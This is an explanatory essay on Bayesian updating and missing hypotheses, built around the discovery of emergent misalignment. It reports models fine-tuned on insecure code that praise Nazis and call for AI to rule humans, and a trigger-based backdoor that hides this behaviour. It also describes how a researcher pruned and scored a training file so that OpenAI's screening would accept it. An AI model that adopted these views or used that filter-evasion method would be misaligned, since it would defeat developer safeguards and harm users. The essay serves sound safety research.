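# Surprising AI behavior as a sign that the list of hypotheses is incomplete

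## Bayesian updating and theories of what training instils

Bayesian updating is a method for changing degrees of belief as new evidence arrives. A reasoner lists the possible explanations, gives each a probability, and adjusts those probabilities to fit the evidence. The method goes back to a 1763 essay by Thomas Bayes, and philosophers and statisticians have built a large theory of rational belief on it. AI researchers also use it, often informally, to weigh competing theories about what training does to a model.

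Bayesian updating shifts belief among the explanations on a list, but it has no step for discovering that the correct explanation is missing. This does no harm in a classroom problem about coins, where the list is complete. We have no guarantee that the list of theories about AI training is complete, and models sometimes behave in ways that none of the existing theories led anyone to expect.

### What training does to a language model

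A language model gets its behavior from training rather than from hand-written rules. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a scientific assessment by more than 100 independent experts, describes how this training works. A model is a network of simple processing units, and a training algorithm adjusts the strengths of the connections between them (the "weights") when the model makes mistakes. In pretraining, developers feed the model an enormous and varied body of data for weeks or months, which produces a "base model" with broad knowledge. Post-training then shapes the base model for use. Two common forms are fine-tuning, which is further training on a smaller, specific dataset such as radiological images or computer code, and reinforcement learning, in which developers reward outputs they want and penalize outputs they don't.

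Developers choose the data and the scoring, then have to experiment to find out what the model learned. Misalignment usually means behavior that conflicts with human values or with what the developers intended. To measure how often it occurs, researchers often use a second language model as a judge. *Semantic Containment as a Fundamental Property of Emergent Misalignment* (2026) follows earlier work in having the judge rate every answer from 0 to 100 for both alignment and coherence. An alignment score of 0 means completely misaligned with human values ("harmful, dangerous, unethical"). An answer counts as misaligned if it scores below 30 for alignment and above 50 for coherence. The coherence threshold keeps gibberish out of the count. These are conventions, and Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) point out in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* that the resulting rates depend on the judge,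 the thresholds and a small set of test questions.

### Theories of goal formation

A theory of goal formation explains which aims and dispositions a model acquires from training, and why. Researchers need such theories because a model's behavior in training often fits several possible goals equally well. Kokotajlo (2025), in *AI Goals Forecast*, illustrates this with an experiment on a tiny neural network that learned to find a piece of cheese in virtual mazes. During training the cheese was always somewhere in the top right area, so the goal "get the cheese" would have worked as well as "go to the top right corner, and once there get the cheese". When the experimenters put the cheese elsewhere, the network went straight past it to the corner.

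No one could have predicted this from the training scores. Kokotajlo attributes the outcome to inductive biases, meaning that some concepts are easier than others for a given kind of network to learn, and he regards predicting these biases as more of an art than a science. A theory of goal formation is useful to the extent that it correctly predicts such outcomes in situations that training did not cover.

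Kokotajlo also gives a real example of such a list, for an imagined future system. The system's main goal might come from the written specification, from what the developers actually intended, or from a distorted version of either. It might also be reward itself, or a proxy that correlated with reward during training. A last category, "other", covers everything else, including possibilities nobody has thought of. Kokotajlo and two fellow forecasters then assign probabilities to these theories and disagree widely, giving reward 50%, 5% and 20%.

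Kokotajlo's own figures for the six categories add up to 260%. This is no slip, since he allows several goals to feature prominently in the same system. But it means that the list is not yet in a form that Bayes' rule can work on. For that, the theories have to exclude one another, so that at most one is true, and their probabilities have to add up to 1. (One could get there by treating each combination of goals as a theory of its own, at the price of a much longer list.)

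### Bayes' rule

Call the theories on the list T₁, T₂ and so on, and call the new result E. Bayes' rule gives the probability of any one theory after the result:

P(T₁ | E) = P(E | T₁) × P(T₁) / P(E)

P(T₁) is the prior, the probability of the theory before the result. P(E | T₁) is the likelihood, the probability that the theory gives to the result. P(T₁ | E) is the posterior, the probability of the theory once the result is in. The denominator, P(E), is the total probability of the evidence. To get it, multiply each theory's likelihood by its prior and add up the products:

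P(E) = P(E | T₁) × P(T₁) + P(E | T₂) × P(T₂) + …

Dividing by P(E) makes the posteriors add up to 1, and *What Makes A Discovery* (2023) accurately describes P(E) as a normalization factor. But that term makes it easy to forget that P(E) is also the probability the reasoner gave to the result before seeing it, taking the whole list of hypotheses into account.

Einstein predicted in 1911 that the Sun would bend light, and Eddington's expeditions observed the effect during the eclipse of May 29, 1919, to the surprise of most physicists. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayesian Epistemology* uses the episode to illustrate a general principle. If a theory entails a result and the result is then observed, confidence in the theory should rise, and the rise should be larger when the result is more surprising. Bayesian updating follows this principle because a surprising result rules out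 the possibilities that held most of the reasoner's belief, and belief in the remaining possibilities is scaled up so that the total is again 1.

The arithmetic of Bayesian updating is easy, but the likelihoods are harder to estimate, as the essay *Bayesian updating in real life is mostly about understanding your hypotheses* argues with AI forecasting in mind. To say how probable a result is under a theory, a person has to understand the theory well enough to reason as if it were true, and few people can do this for any theory about AI except their own. The essay adds that it is usually too early to update at all until the reasoner has at least one concrete hypothesis, and ideally two, that explain most of the evidence.

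### An invented example

The following example is invented, numbers included. Two theories are on the list.

- **Theory L** (for "local"): fine-tuning changes only the behavior that the fine-tuning data covers.
- **Theory W** (for "weakening"): fine-tuning changes that behavior and also weakens the model's refusals, so that it complies more readily with harmful requests.

Before the experiment the researchers have no preference, so each theory has a prior of 0.5. They then fine-tune a model on one thing only, writing insecure code. Afterwards they put an open question to it that has nothing to do with code, and the model volunteers the opinion that AIs should rule humans. This is the result E. (Real experiments have produced answers of this kind, an effect known as emergent misalignment, which its discoverers came upon by accident, according to *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (2026).)

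Under theory L, the answer is almost inexplicable, because a question about anything except code should get the same reply as before. Suppose its likelihood is 0.001. Under theory W, the likelihood is somewhat higher, perhaps 0.02, because a model with weaker safeguards might give many kinds of answers. It is still low because nobody made a harmful request, so the model had nothing to refuse.

| Theory | Prior | Likelihood of E | Prior × likelihood | Posterior |
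|---|---|---|---|---|
| L | 0.5 | 0.001 | 0.0005 | 0.048 |
| W | 0.5 | 0.02 | 0.0100 | 0.952 |
| Sum | 1 | | 0.0105 | 1 |

The total probability of the evidence is 0.0105, and W rises from 0.5 to about 0.95.

*Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) argues for a hypothesis roughly similar to W, that fine-tuning on insecure code erodes the internal structures a model's alignment depends on. This hypothesis is more detailed than W, and the invented numbers don't test it.

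### Why W wins

W is now almost certain, even though it predicted E poorly, with a probability of only 0.02. Its posterior is 0.95 because E was twenty times less likely under L, and because the list has only two hypotheses, whose posteriors must add up to 1, so any probability L loses goes to W.

Suppose instead that E had a likelihood of 1 under W and 0.05 under L. The ratio is again 20 to 1 and the posterior for W is again 0.952, but here a successful prediction supports W, much as one supported Einstein's theory in 1919. Nobody could tell the two cases apart from the posterior alone. The total probability of E does differ, at 0.525 in this case and 0.0105 in the earlier one, where W didn't predict the result.

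More evidence of the same kind makes matters worse. Suppose a second team fine-tunes a different model on insecure code and gets the same sort of answer, and suppose the two results are independent on each theory. The odds for W go from 20 to 1 to 400 to 1, which is a posterior of 0.9975. Meanwhile the probability that W gave to the pair of results has dropped to 0.0004, or one in 2,500. The reasoner grows surer of W with every result that W failed to predict. (Independence matters here. A second strange answer from the same model would be weaker evidence than this, for the same reason that repeating an identical medical test on the same patient is.)

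The figure of 0.95 can be read as correct. The Stanford Encyclopedia entry describes a view, which it traces to Shimony and Salmon, that people typically consider only some of the possibilities and hold their degrees of belief on the condition that the truth is among them. On this view, the calculation shows that W has a probability of 0.95 *if either L or W is true*. The error is to quote the number without that condition. A developer who took W to be 95% certain would put its effort into restoring the model's refusals, and if neither theory is right, it might end up with a model that refuses every harmful request but still argues that AIs should rule.

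### Reweighting and enlarging

So far this section has covered only reweighting, which means changing the probabilities of theories already in the hypothesis set. That set contains the theories that a reasoner has stated and given a probability. Enlarging it means adding a theory that nobody had stated before, which reweighting cannot do, however long it continues. For example, by 1915 astronomers had known for at least fifty years about an anomaly in Mercury's orbit that Newtonian theory did not entail. Einstein then worked out that general relativity did entail it. Astronomers could not have added general relativity to the set by shifting belief among the older explanations, because somebody had to formulate the theory first.

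Suppose someone proposes a third theory on which E is unsurprising, with a likelihood of 0.4. The researchers give it a prior of 0.1 and cut L and W to 0.45 each. The products are now 0.00045 for L, 0.009 for W and 0.04 for the third theory, and the total probability of the evidence rises from 0.0105 to about 0.049. The third theory ends at 0.81, W falls to 0.18 and L to 0.01. W is still twenty times as probable as L. *Bayesian Double Descent* (2025), which takes up the statistician Dennis Lindley's idea of "extending the conversation", notes that, in general, adding a model changes the total probability of the evidence but not the ratios among the old models. In the Stanford Encyclopedia's notation, odds of 1 to 2 between two theories become 1 to 2 to *x* when a third is added.

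The result depends heavily on the prior *x*, and the value of 0.1 was arbitrary. With a prior of 0.001, the third theory would end with a posterior probability of just under 4%, and W would keep a comfortable lead. *What Makes A Discovery* recommends that scientists state their priors before the data come in, so that they can't change them afterwards. That is good advice for L and W, but nobody can follow it for a theory they thought of because of E.

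Formal work on the problem has gone in two directions. In *Unforeseen Evidence*, Piermont (2019) proposes a rule called extended Bayesianism, which lets the posterior cover more possibilities than the prior did and reduces to ordinary Bayesian updating when the reasoner becomes aware of nothing new. By design, the rule puts few restrictions on the probabilities of the new possibilities, so it doesn't fix *x* either. It also takes the new awareness as given, so it doesn't help the reasoner decide when to look for new possibilities.

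Rathmanner and Hutter (2011), in *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction*, note that Bayesianism requires an explicit choice of which explanations to consider. They favor a more radical approach, devised by the mathematician Ray Solomonoff, which makes this choice once by including every hypothesis that a computer could express. A reasoner who used it would never have to add a hypothesis. But no computer can carry out the full calculation, and Rathmanner and Hutter themselves treat it as a gold standard to approximate. A research group that has written down L and W therefore still has only two theories to compare.

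Surprising AI behavior repeatedly leaves researchers to decide whether a result like E calls for a third theory or only for reweighting the two they have. Bayes' rule doesn't settle this, because it gives W a probability of 0.95 whether W is true or the truth is not on the list. If W is true, a result to which it gives a 2% chance will still turn up about once in fifty such experiments, and a group that builds a new theory each time will collect many false ones. But such a result is also the best hint the group is likely to get if the truth is not on the list.

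## Emergent misalignment: what was found and whom it surprised

In February 2025 Jan Betley, Daniel Tan, Niels Warncke and colleagues reported discovering emergent misalignment, which is broad misbehavior in a model fine-tuned only on a narrow, flawed task. They had fine-tuned language models to write insecure code, and the models then started to praise Nazis, give dangerous advice and call for AI to enslave humans. No theory had led the researchers to look for this, and people still disagree about whether anyone should have been surprised.

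### An accidental discovery

Owain Evans, the paper's last author, told Filan (2025) that the team was studying whether language models can describe their own behavior. For example, a model fine-tuned to always take the riskier of two options tends to describe itself as bold when asked about itself. The fine-tuning data contain only the choices, so the model has to work out the description.

The team submitted a paper on this to a conference with an October 1, 2024 deadline, then spent more than three months on extra experiments. Betley used some of that time to retry an experiment that had failed. The plan was to train OpenAI's GPT-4o to write code with security holes and then ask it whether it knew it was doing so. The first attempt had failed because OpenAI's automatic screening rejected the training file.

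Betley got the file through the screening by removing examples that looked suspicious, such as those containing a variable called "evil_payload". When that wasn't enough, he had GPT-4o rate each remaining example from 0 to 100 for how suspicious it would look to a layperson, then looked for the cutoff that kept the most examples while the file still passed. About 6,000 examples remained. In each one, a user asks for a simple piece of code, and the assistant supplies code with a vulnerability and doesn't mention it.

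While trying out the fine-tuned model, Betley asked it how aligned it was with human values, though the plan had been to ask about the code. The model gave itself a far lower rating than the original GPT-4o gave itself. His colleague Anna Sztyber suggested checking whether it really was misaligned by asking for a napalm recipe, and the model refused. The two then asked it for three thoughts about humans and AIs, and after some tries it gave a clearly misaligned answer.

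The team could easily have missed the effect. It is very weak with 2,000 examples instead of 6,000, so a somewhat stricter screening system would probably have hidden it. The published wording of the question about three thoughts gets a misaligned answer only about 5% of the time. If the early wording had the same rate, ten tries would have had a 40% chance of producing at least one such answer (1 − 0.95¹⁰), and twenty tries a 64% chance.

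Surprising results can reveal gaps in a list of theories only if somebody observes them, and researchers mostly run the experiments that their existing theories make interesting. Neither theory L (fine-tuning changes only what the data cover) nor theory W (it also weakens refusals) gives any reason to ask a code-writing model for its opinion of humanity twenty times.

### The controls

Evans told Filan that he was skeptical at first. Heavy fine-tuning on a narrow task can break a model, and some of a broken model's random answers will look misaligned. The team therefore ran a series of controls, comparison experiments that change one feature at a time.

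The original GPT-4o gave essentially no misaligned answers in thousands of samples. The insecure-code model gave them about 20% of the time on eight questions the team had selected, and about 6% of the time on questions the team had fixed in advance. The 6% figure is the fairer estimate of how common the behavior is, because the selected questions tended to elicit it.

In the most direct control, the team kept the users' requests almost the same but replaced the insecure code with secure code. The resulting model showed little or no misalignment. Evans puts any remaining rate at 1 or 2% and thinks ordinary randomness on unfamiliar questions could explain it. So training on thousands of coding examples is not enough to cause the effect, and the vulnerabilities in the code matter.

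The vulnerabilities aren't enough to cause the misalignment either. In another version, the user asks for insecure code and gives a harmless reason, such as a computer security class. The assistant's replies stay identical, according to The Decoder's *Training AI on bad code makes it admire Hitler*, but the misalignment mostly disappears. (Evans told 80,000 Hours, a nonprofit with a podcast on AI risk, that there is a complication his group calls "conditional misalignment", but that the change still has a dramatic effect.) This version is probably the most informative control. The model learns to write the same code in both versions, so the code alone can't explain the difference. The versions differ in whether writing the code is a way of harming the user.

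The team also compared its model with a jailbroken one, meaning a model fine-tuned to accept harmful requests. Evans (2025) reported in *Emergent Misalignment*, an April talk, that the jailbroken model complies with harmful requests but rarely volunteers anything hostile. The insecure-code model does volunteer hostile opinions, yet it mostly refuses harmful requests, as it did the one about napalm, though it complies somewhat more often than the original GPT-4o.

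This counts against theory W, which predicts that refusals should weaken. In the real model they mostly held. In the invented calculation, W's probability rose to 0.95 because W fit a single strange answer less badly than L did. Someone who had stopped there would have been confident in a theory whose main prediction was largely wrong. One reader has disputed the comparison, however, objecting that the two models had nearly the same rate of misaligned answers on the questions fixed in advance, 5.7% for the insecure-code model and 5.2% for the jailbroken one.

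Other experiments changed the training data more radically. In one, the team told a model to be evil and had it generate number sequences, which included numbers like 666 and 911. They then fine-tuned a fresh model on the sequences, without the instruction to be evil. That model also gave misaligned answers, but only when the questions were formatted like the training data. In another experiment, the training data showed the assistant writing insecure code only when the prompt contained a certain trigger. The resulting model was misaligned when the trigger was present and seemed normal otherwise, so a developer who didn't know the trigger would find nothing wrong.

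Finally, Evans reported the effect in base models. This counts against an idea that several people proposed when the paper came out, that the fine-tuning had reversed the model's earlier safety training. A base model has no safety training to reverse, yet the base models were more misaligned than the post-trained ones when the team evaluated both the same way.

Turner, Soligo and colleagues (2025) extended the result in *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment* by fine-tuning models on bad medical advice, risky financial advice and dangerous suggestions about extreme sports. They got misaligned answers up to 40% of the time, with 99% of answers coherent, and saw the effect in models as small as half a billion parameters. However, *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) cites a replication attempt that found consistent misalignment in only 2 of 12 open-weight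 models. Domingues and colleagues note that researchers still disagree about why narrow data should have such broad effects.

### The survey of researchers

The team that discovered emergent misalignment expected people to say afterwards that they had seen it coming. So before publishing, sometime between late 2024 and the announcement on February 25, 2025, the team surveyed AI safety researchers. The survey gave them a long list of possible experimental results and asked how surprising each one would be. The list mixed the team's actual results with other plausible ones, and the respondents didn't know which were real.

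When Evans announced the paper, he reported that respondents overall found the real results highly surprising, especially the mentions of Hitler and the hostility to humans. The blogger thezvi quotes his summary in *On Emergent Misalignment*.

Later papers describe this a little more strongly. According to the abstract of *Emergent Misalignment is Easy, Narrow Misalignment is Hard*, "a pre-registered survey of experts failed to predict this result". (Pre-registration means fixing a study's plan before collecting the answers.) But rating a listed result as surprising is not quite the same as failing to predict it, because the respondents only had to say how plausible the result looked and didn't have to come up with it themselves.

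This makes the survey more telling in one respect, because people often fail to predict things they would have thought quite likely if somebody had mentioned them. These respondents were told of the possibility and still found it implausible. In terms of Bayes' rule, they assigned a low P(E), the overall probability of the result across all their theories.

We can't tell from the survey why respondents gave the result a low value. A respondent might have had no theory that made the result likely, and would then need to add a hypothesis to explain it. Another might have had such a theory but thought the theory improbable, and would only need to give it more weight.

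The survey is also modest evidence. Evans calls it "a little survey", and neither his announcement nor The Decoder's report gives the number of respondents. The people who ran it had a stake in the result being surprising. Even so, it is much better evidence than asking people afterward what they would have expected.

### Who had expected it?

Many people claimed afterward that they had expected the result. thezvi argues that most of them were misremembering, and quotes another commenter, Janus, who asked why none of them had ever mentioned it.

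Some of the reactions he collected are more specific and don't divide neatly into surprised and unsurprised. Colin Fraser wrote that he was surprised even though he had predicted the result. He had predicted that interfering with some of a model's preferences would disturb others in unpredictable ways. Teortaxes had expected a general loss of ability plus some bad habits close to the training task, such as offering to hack things when asked to analyze code. Roon said that emergent misalignment itself didn't surprise him, because chatbot personas (coherent characters that a model learns from its training text and can take on) obviously draw on the characters available in pretraining. But he was surprised by how far the model generalized from bad code alone.

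Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long argued that advanced AI will probably not want what its developers intended, said he would not have predicted this outcome. He took it as possibly good news, because it suggested that a model's good traits are linked. *What about the experimental result suggesting good behaviors correlate?*, part of the online supplement to his book with Nate Soares, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, treats the result as a small positive update. Alex Turner of Google DeepMind took it as bad news, because he had already assumed that good behavior generalizes well, and this was a strange and unwelcome generalization.

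The most serious argument that emergent misalignment should not have been surprising comes from people with a broad theory of training, which holds that nobody understands training well enough to say what a model will end up caring about. A model might want to seize control of its own reward signal, follow a moral principle that no human would recognize, or care only about predicting text. On this view, the only safe prediction is that developers won't get what they wanted, and emergent misalignment is one more odd generalization of the kind the theory had predicted for years. Its proponents conclude that researchers can't foresee how models will generalize, and that it would be a mistake to concentrate on fixing this oddity because the next one will look different.

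The opposing case is that several features of the result were new even to people who expected trouble.

- **The form of the misbehavior.** Earlier writing on misalignment often imagined goals that were alien and hard to interpret. These models behave like cartoon villains, and any reader can recognize the type.
- **The source.** The usual suspects were a flawed reward or the quirks of the learning algorithm. Here the villainy seems to come from pretraining text, which is full of malicious characters.
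- **The ease of reversal.** Fine-tuning an affected model on a few examples of secure code brings back much of its good behavior. One would not expect this if the model had acquired deep and alien goals.

Both arguments are reasonable, and they conflict less than they seem to, because people who say they expected the result are usually describing it in general terms ("the model generalized in some odd way"), while people who say it was new are describing it in detail.

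### How the grain of description changes the likelihood

The following numbers are invented, but they show how much the description matters. Compare two theories.

- **The broad theory**: training generalizes in odd ways, and no kind of oddness is more likely than any other.
- **The persona theory**: fine-tuning on a harmful task tends to shift the model toward a malicious persona that it learned in pretraining.

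Without the clause about no kind being more likely, both theories could be true at once, because a shift toward a malicious persona is itself an odd generalization.

The broad theory assigns a probability of 0.9 to some odd generalization occurring. Suppose there are 50 kinds, one of which is villain-like behavior across unrelated topics. The broad theory divides the 0.9 evenly among them, so villain-like behavior gets 0.9 / 50 = 0.018. The persona theory assigns only 0.4 to some odd generalization occurring, but this consists of 0.3 for villain-like behavior and 0.1 for the other 49 kinds combined.

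| Description of the result | Broad theory | Persona theory | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| "The model generalized in some odd way" | 0.9 | 0.4 | 2.25 to 1 for the broad theory |
| "The model became villain-like on unrelated topics" | 0.018 | 0.3 | about 17 to 1 for the persona theory |

If the theories start out equally probable, the broad theory ends up at 69% under the coarse description, while the persona theory ends up at 94% under the fine one. Both rows describe the same experiment, and both calculations are correct.

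The two rows are consistent. Given that something odd happened, the probability of villain-like behavior is 0.3 / 0.4 = 0.75 under the persona theory and 1/50 = 0.02 under the broad theory. This detail favors the persona theory by 37.5 to 1. The coarse description favors the broad theory by 2.25 to 1, and dividing 37.5 by 2.25 gives the figure of about 17 to 1 in favor of the persona theory. Someone who uses only the coarse description leaves out the evidence against the broad theory.

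In principle, the fine description is the right one because a reasoner should update on everything they have learned. The researchers learned that the model praised Nazis, not just that it did something odd. thezvi makes the same point informally about Fraser's forecast, which he calls correct but not worth many "Bayes points".

Detail about the model's behavior is worth including as long as the two theories give it different probabilities. Including other detail does no harm. For example, the model invited particular Nazis to its imaginary dinner party, and any theory gives that exact guest list a tiny probability. But if both theories give the list the same probability once the model is acting like a villain, that probability cancels out of the ratio.

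The number of kinds is harder to settle, because nobody knows how to count them. With 5 kinds instead of 50, the broad theory would give villain-like behavior a probability of 0.18, and the persona theory would lead by less than 2 to 1. With 3 kinds the theories would tie. Real disagreements about emergent misalignment also depend on how people count kinds of behavior. The reader who questioned the jailbreak comparison also doubts that the follow-up experiments show broad misalignment at all. In his view, a model that learns to give bad medical advice and then gives bad relationship advice has stayed within the category of bad advice. Turner, Soligo and colleagues agree with him about what the model did, but reply that going from recommending the wrong vitamin to suggesting that a user murder her husband is a big jump.

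### What each side gets right

People who held the broad theory are right that the result doesn't refute it. The theory gives the result a likelihood of only 0.018, but it gives the same likelihood to each of the 50 kinds, and a 90% chance that one of them will happen. The experimenters could have described any result as one to which the theory gave less than 2%. The low likelihood counts against the broad theory only when a rival theory gives the result a higher one.

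They can also fairly object that the persona theory's supporters worked out its details after seeing the result. It is easy to give the theory a prior of 0.3 after reading about the dinner party. If it deserves a prior of only 0.05, it ends up at about 47%, roughly level with the broad theory. Roon's comment suggests that a version of the persona theory existed beforehand, but even he had not expected the effect to extend this far from insecure code.

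They are also right to warn that the next odd generalization may have nothing to do with malicious personas, and that a developer who has prepared only for those will not be ready for it.

People who found the result new are right that the broad theory gave nobody any guidance. The theory would have fit about equally well if the security-class control had made the misalignment worse, or if base models had been immune, so researchers can't use it to choose the next experiment or decide which training data to avoid.

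They are also right that a very broad theory on the list can hide the fact that a better one is missing, as long as the group describes its results broadly too. This matters more for finding missing theories. Suppose that, before anyone had stated the persona theory, a group gave equal weight to theory L and the broad theory, and that L gave almost no chance to any odd generalization. If the group described the result coarsely, its probability would be about 0.45, and the group would see nothing to explain. With a fine description, the probability would be about 0.009.

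In *Alignment Forecasting*, Chen, Lee and colleagues (2026) test detailed prediction with a benchmark of over 5,000 questions. Each question names a model, a fine-tuning dataset and a type of misbehavior, such as sycophancy or deception. The forecaster predicts whether fine-tuning that model on that dataset will clearly increase that misbehavior. A general expectation that something odd will happen doesn't help, because the answer is yes in only about 22% of the test cases and the forecaster has to identify which ones.

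Leading language models did poorly when the researchers simply asked them for a forecast. They scored between 0.48 and 0.65, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is a perfect ranking of the cases, even though they were trained long after emergent misalignment became famous. A purpose-built system scored 0.80 on models and datasets it had not seen. It relies mostly on how strongly a dataset pushes toward whichever misbehavior it encourages most, even if that isn't the misbehavior being forecast.

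The poor scores support the view that generalization is hard to foresee, even for a forecaster who knows that this effect exists. The better score suggests that the effect has a structure a detailed theory could capture, since a push toward one bad trait helps predict the others. This success is limited because Chen and colleagues measured misbehavior with multiple-choice questions, which are only a proxy for what a model does in open conversation. Their system also learned from many earlier fine-tuning runs, whereas the surveyed researchers had only their existing theories.

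## How surprise is measured

The surveyed researchers rated the emergent misalignment results as highly surprising. This could mean that they had thought the results improbable, or that the results changed their minds about how training works. *A taxonomy of surprise definitions* (Modirshanechi, Brea and Gerstner, 2022) illustrates the same ambiguity with someone who expects a warm morning but opens the curtains and sees fresh snow. They could be surprised because their expectation was wrong, or because they now have to trust the weather forecast less. These two kinds of surprise have different formulas, which can give opposite answers when the list of theories is incomplete.

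### Shannon surprise and Bayesian surprise

Shannon surprise, which comes from Claude Shannon's information theory of 1948, depends only on how improbable the result was:

Shannon surprise = −log₂ P(E)

P(E) is again the total probability of the evidence. Base-2 logarithms give surprise in bits. A certain result scores 0 bits, a result with probability 1/2 scores 1 bit, and each further halving of the probability adds one bit. In the invented example, theories L (local change) and W (weakened refusals) together gave the model's call for AI rule a probability of 0.0105. Its Shannon surprise is therefore 6.6 bits, slightly more than the 6 bits for correctly guessing six coin flips in a row.

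Bayesian surprise depends on how far the result moves the reasoner's beliefs. Pierre Baldi introduced it in 2002, and Itti and Baldi, in *Bayesian Surprise Attracts Human Attention*, developed it into a general theory. They measure the distance between the prior and the posterior by relative entropy, also known as Kullback-Leibler divergence:

Bayesian surprise = Σ P(T | E) × log₂ [P(T | E) / P(T)]

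The sum runs over all the theories in the set. For each theory, take the factor by which its probability changed, take the logarithm, and weight it by the theory's posterior. In the example, W's probability nearly doubled, from 0.5 to 0.952, which gives a logarithm of 0.93. L's probability fell to less than a tenth of its prior, which gives −3.39. The weighted sum is 0.952 × 0.93 − 0.048 × 3.39, or 0.72 bits. (Itti and Baldi call the unit a "wow", one wow being a doubling of a single theory's probability.)

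Relative entropy isn't symmetric, and researchers use it in both directions. Modirshanechi and colleagues put the prior first, which gives 1.23 bits for the same example. The choice doesn't affect the argument below, because both versions are zero when beliefs don't change.

### When every theory fails equally

Now suppose that W, like L, gives the result a likelihood of 0.001. The total probability of the result drops to 0.001, and Shannon surprise rises to 10 bits. But the two likelihoods are equal, so both theories keep their probability of 0.5 and Bayesian surprise falls to zero.

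Bayesian surprise measures only how much probability shifts among the theories already in the set. If every theory gave the observation the same low probability, Bayesian surprise is zero, however low that probability was. For anyone who suspects that a theory is missing, this is the most important difference between the two measures.

A little algebra shows where the rest of the surprise goes. By Bayes' rule, the factor by which a theory's probability changes equals its likelihood divided by P(E). Substituting this into the formula for Bayesian surprise gives

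Shannon surprise = Bayesian surprise + remainder

The remainder is the average of the result's Shannon surprise under each theory alone, weighted by the theories' posterior probabilities. It measures how improbable the result still looks after the reasoner has updated.

| Case | Likelihood under L | Likelihood under W | Shannon surprise | Bayesian surprise | Remainder |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original example | 0.001 | 0.02 | 6.57 | 0.72 | 5.85 |
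| Both theories fail equally | 0.001 | 0.001 | 9.97 | 0 | 9.97 |
| W predicts the result | 0.05 | 1 | 0.93 | 0.72 | 0.21 |

Bayesian surprise is the same in the first and third rows, although W predicted the result in only one of them. The remainder differs between the two rows.

The middle row requires exactly equal likelihoods, which are rare, but something very similar happens whenever one theory already has almost all the probability. When the second team in the invented example got the same strange answer, the probability of W rose from 0.952 to 0.9975. That result has a Shannon surprise of 5.7 bits, not much less than the first, because W still gives it a low probability. Its Bayesian surprise is only 0.06 bits, because the reasoner's beliefs had little room to change.

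Itti and Baldi reach the opposite verdict about a result that is very improbable under both of two theories. They call it a "false positive" because an observer who attended to it would waste effort and learn nothing useful about which theory is better.

That is correct if one of the two theories has to be true. It also suits a study of where people look. The study tracked the eyes of eight people watching video clips and compared six computational measures of what might attract a glance. Bayesian surprise predicted gaze best, scoring nearly 20% better than the next-best measure. Of all gaze shifts, 72% went to places more surprising than average, rising to 84% for places that all four viewers of a clip looked at together. Surprise was computed for simple features such as color and motion, over a fixed family of models. The experiment is good evidence about human attention, but it didn't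 test whether Bayesian surprise can reveal that the family lacks the right model.

### Puzzlement, enlightenment and confidence

Modirshanechi and colleagues compare 18 definitions of surprise. They start from a distinction neuroscientists had already made between puzzlement surprise, which measures how puzzling an observation is, and enlightenment surprise, which measures how much the observer learned from it. Shannon surprise is a type of puzzlement surprise, and Bayesian surprise is a type of enlightenment surprise.

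In these terms, when L and W fail equally, there is puzzlement without enlightenment. The reasoner sees something very improbable but learns nothing from it about the theories on the list.

Modirshanechi and colleagues split puzzlement further, into measures of failed prediction, measures that detect a change in the environment, and measures that account for the reasoner's confidence. Confidence-corrected surprise, which Faraji and two co-authors proposed in 2018, is in the third group. It reflects the idea that a violated expectation should be more surprising to someone who was sure of it. It is the relative entropy between the reasoner's belief before the result and the belief that a newcomer, who started with no preference among the theories, would hold after updating on the same result.

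Suppose a researcher is 99% sure of L when the original result arrives, and the same result leaves the newcomer 95% sure of W. Confidence-corrected surprise is 4.3 bits. Bayesian surprise is less than half a bit in either direction, because the researcher's strong prior keeps most of the probability on L. The correction is useful here because it shows that a confident person has seen evidence that would have convinced someone else.

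Confidence-corrected surprise doesn't help with a missing theory, however. If L and W both give the result a likelihood of 0.001, the newcomer stays undecided and the researcher's surprise is 0.92 bits, the same as if both theories had given it a likelihood of 0.5. This is because the newcomer's belief depends only on the ratio between the likelihoods, not on their size. Bayes-factor surprise, a measure meant for deciding when to reset a belief, has the same limitation because it is a ratio of two probabilities.

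### Improbable but not surprising

Shannon surprise gives far too many false alarms, although it seems to be the better warning sign. In a lottery with a million tickets and one winner, every possible outcome has a Shannon surprise of about 20 bits. Some ticket had to win, and the winning number gives no reason to doubt anyone's theory of the lottery. Baras and Na'aman give more ordinary examples in *What Makes Something Surprising?*, such as the exact number of specks of dust on a desk, which surprises nobody even though nobody would have expected it.

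Language models routinely produce improbable results. A model writes by picking one word or piece of a word at a time, each with some probability given the text so far. *Human Perception of Surprise* (Chhibber, Goh and colleagues, 2018) describes how Shannon surprise extends to a sentence by adding up the logarithms for its words. If each word in a bland 100-word paragraph about baking bread had a probability of 1/2, the paragraph would score 100 bits, about fifteen times the Shannon surprise of the model's call for AI rule.

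The comparison is unfair because the 6.6 bits are for a whole class of answers and the 100 bits are for one exact wording, but the formula applies to both. Anyone who uses low probability as a sign of a missing theory therefore needs a further condition to exclude lotteries and bread recipes.

### Weaver and Good: compare with what is typical

The mathematician Warren Weaver proposed one such condition in 1948. His surprise index, as *A surprising result about surprise index* (2024) presents it, compares the probability of the actual outcome with the probability of a typical one:

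Surprise index of outcome i = (Σ pⱼ²) / pᵢ

The numerator is the average probability of the outcome that occurs, so likely outcomes count for more because they occur more often. In the lottery, both the numerator and the denominator are one in a million, so the index is 1 for every ticket. Rare outcomes aren't surprising if all the outcomes are equally rare. If the outcome is instead the number of legs on a randomly chosen person, the numerator is close to 1 because nearly everyone has two, and any other number gets a high index.

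The statistician I. J. Good took up the idea, and *I.J. Good's Shorter Publications List* includes a 1956 paper on the surprise index for a standard family of continuous distributions. The logarithmic version associated with him is the Shannon surprise of the actual outcome minus the average Shannon surprise of all the possible outcomes. The bread recipe scores about zero on this measure, because nearly any 100-word answer from that model would have carried about 100 bits.

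This approach at first works well on emergent misalignment. The possible answers to the open question can be sorted into two classes, those that call for AIs to rule, with probability 0.0105, and all the others, with probability 0.9895. Weaver's index for the first class is about 93. If the likelihood of that class is only 0.001 under both L and W, the index is about 998. Unlike Bayesian surprise, the index rises when the result is unlikely under every theory.

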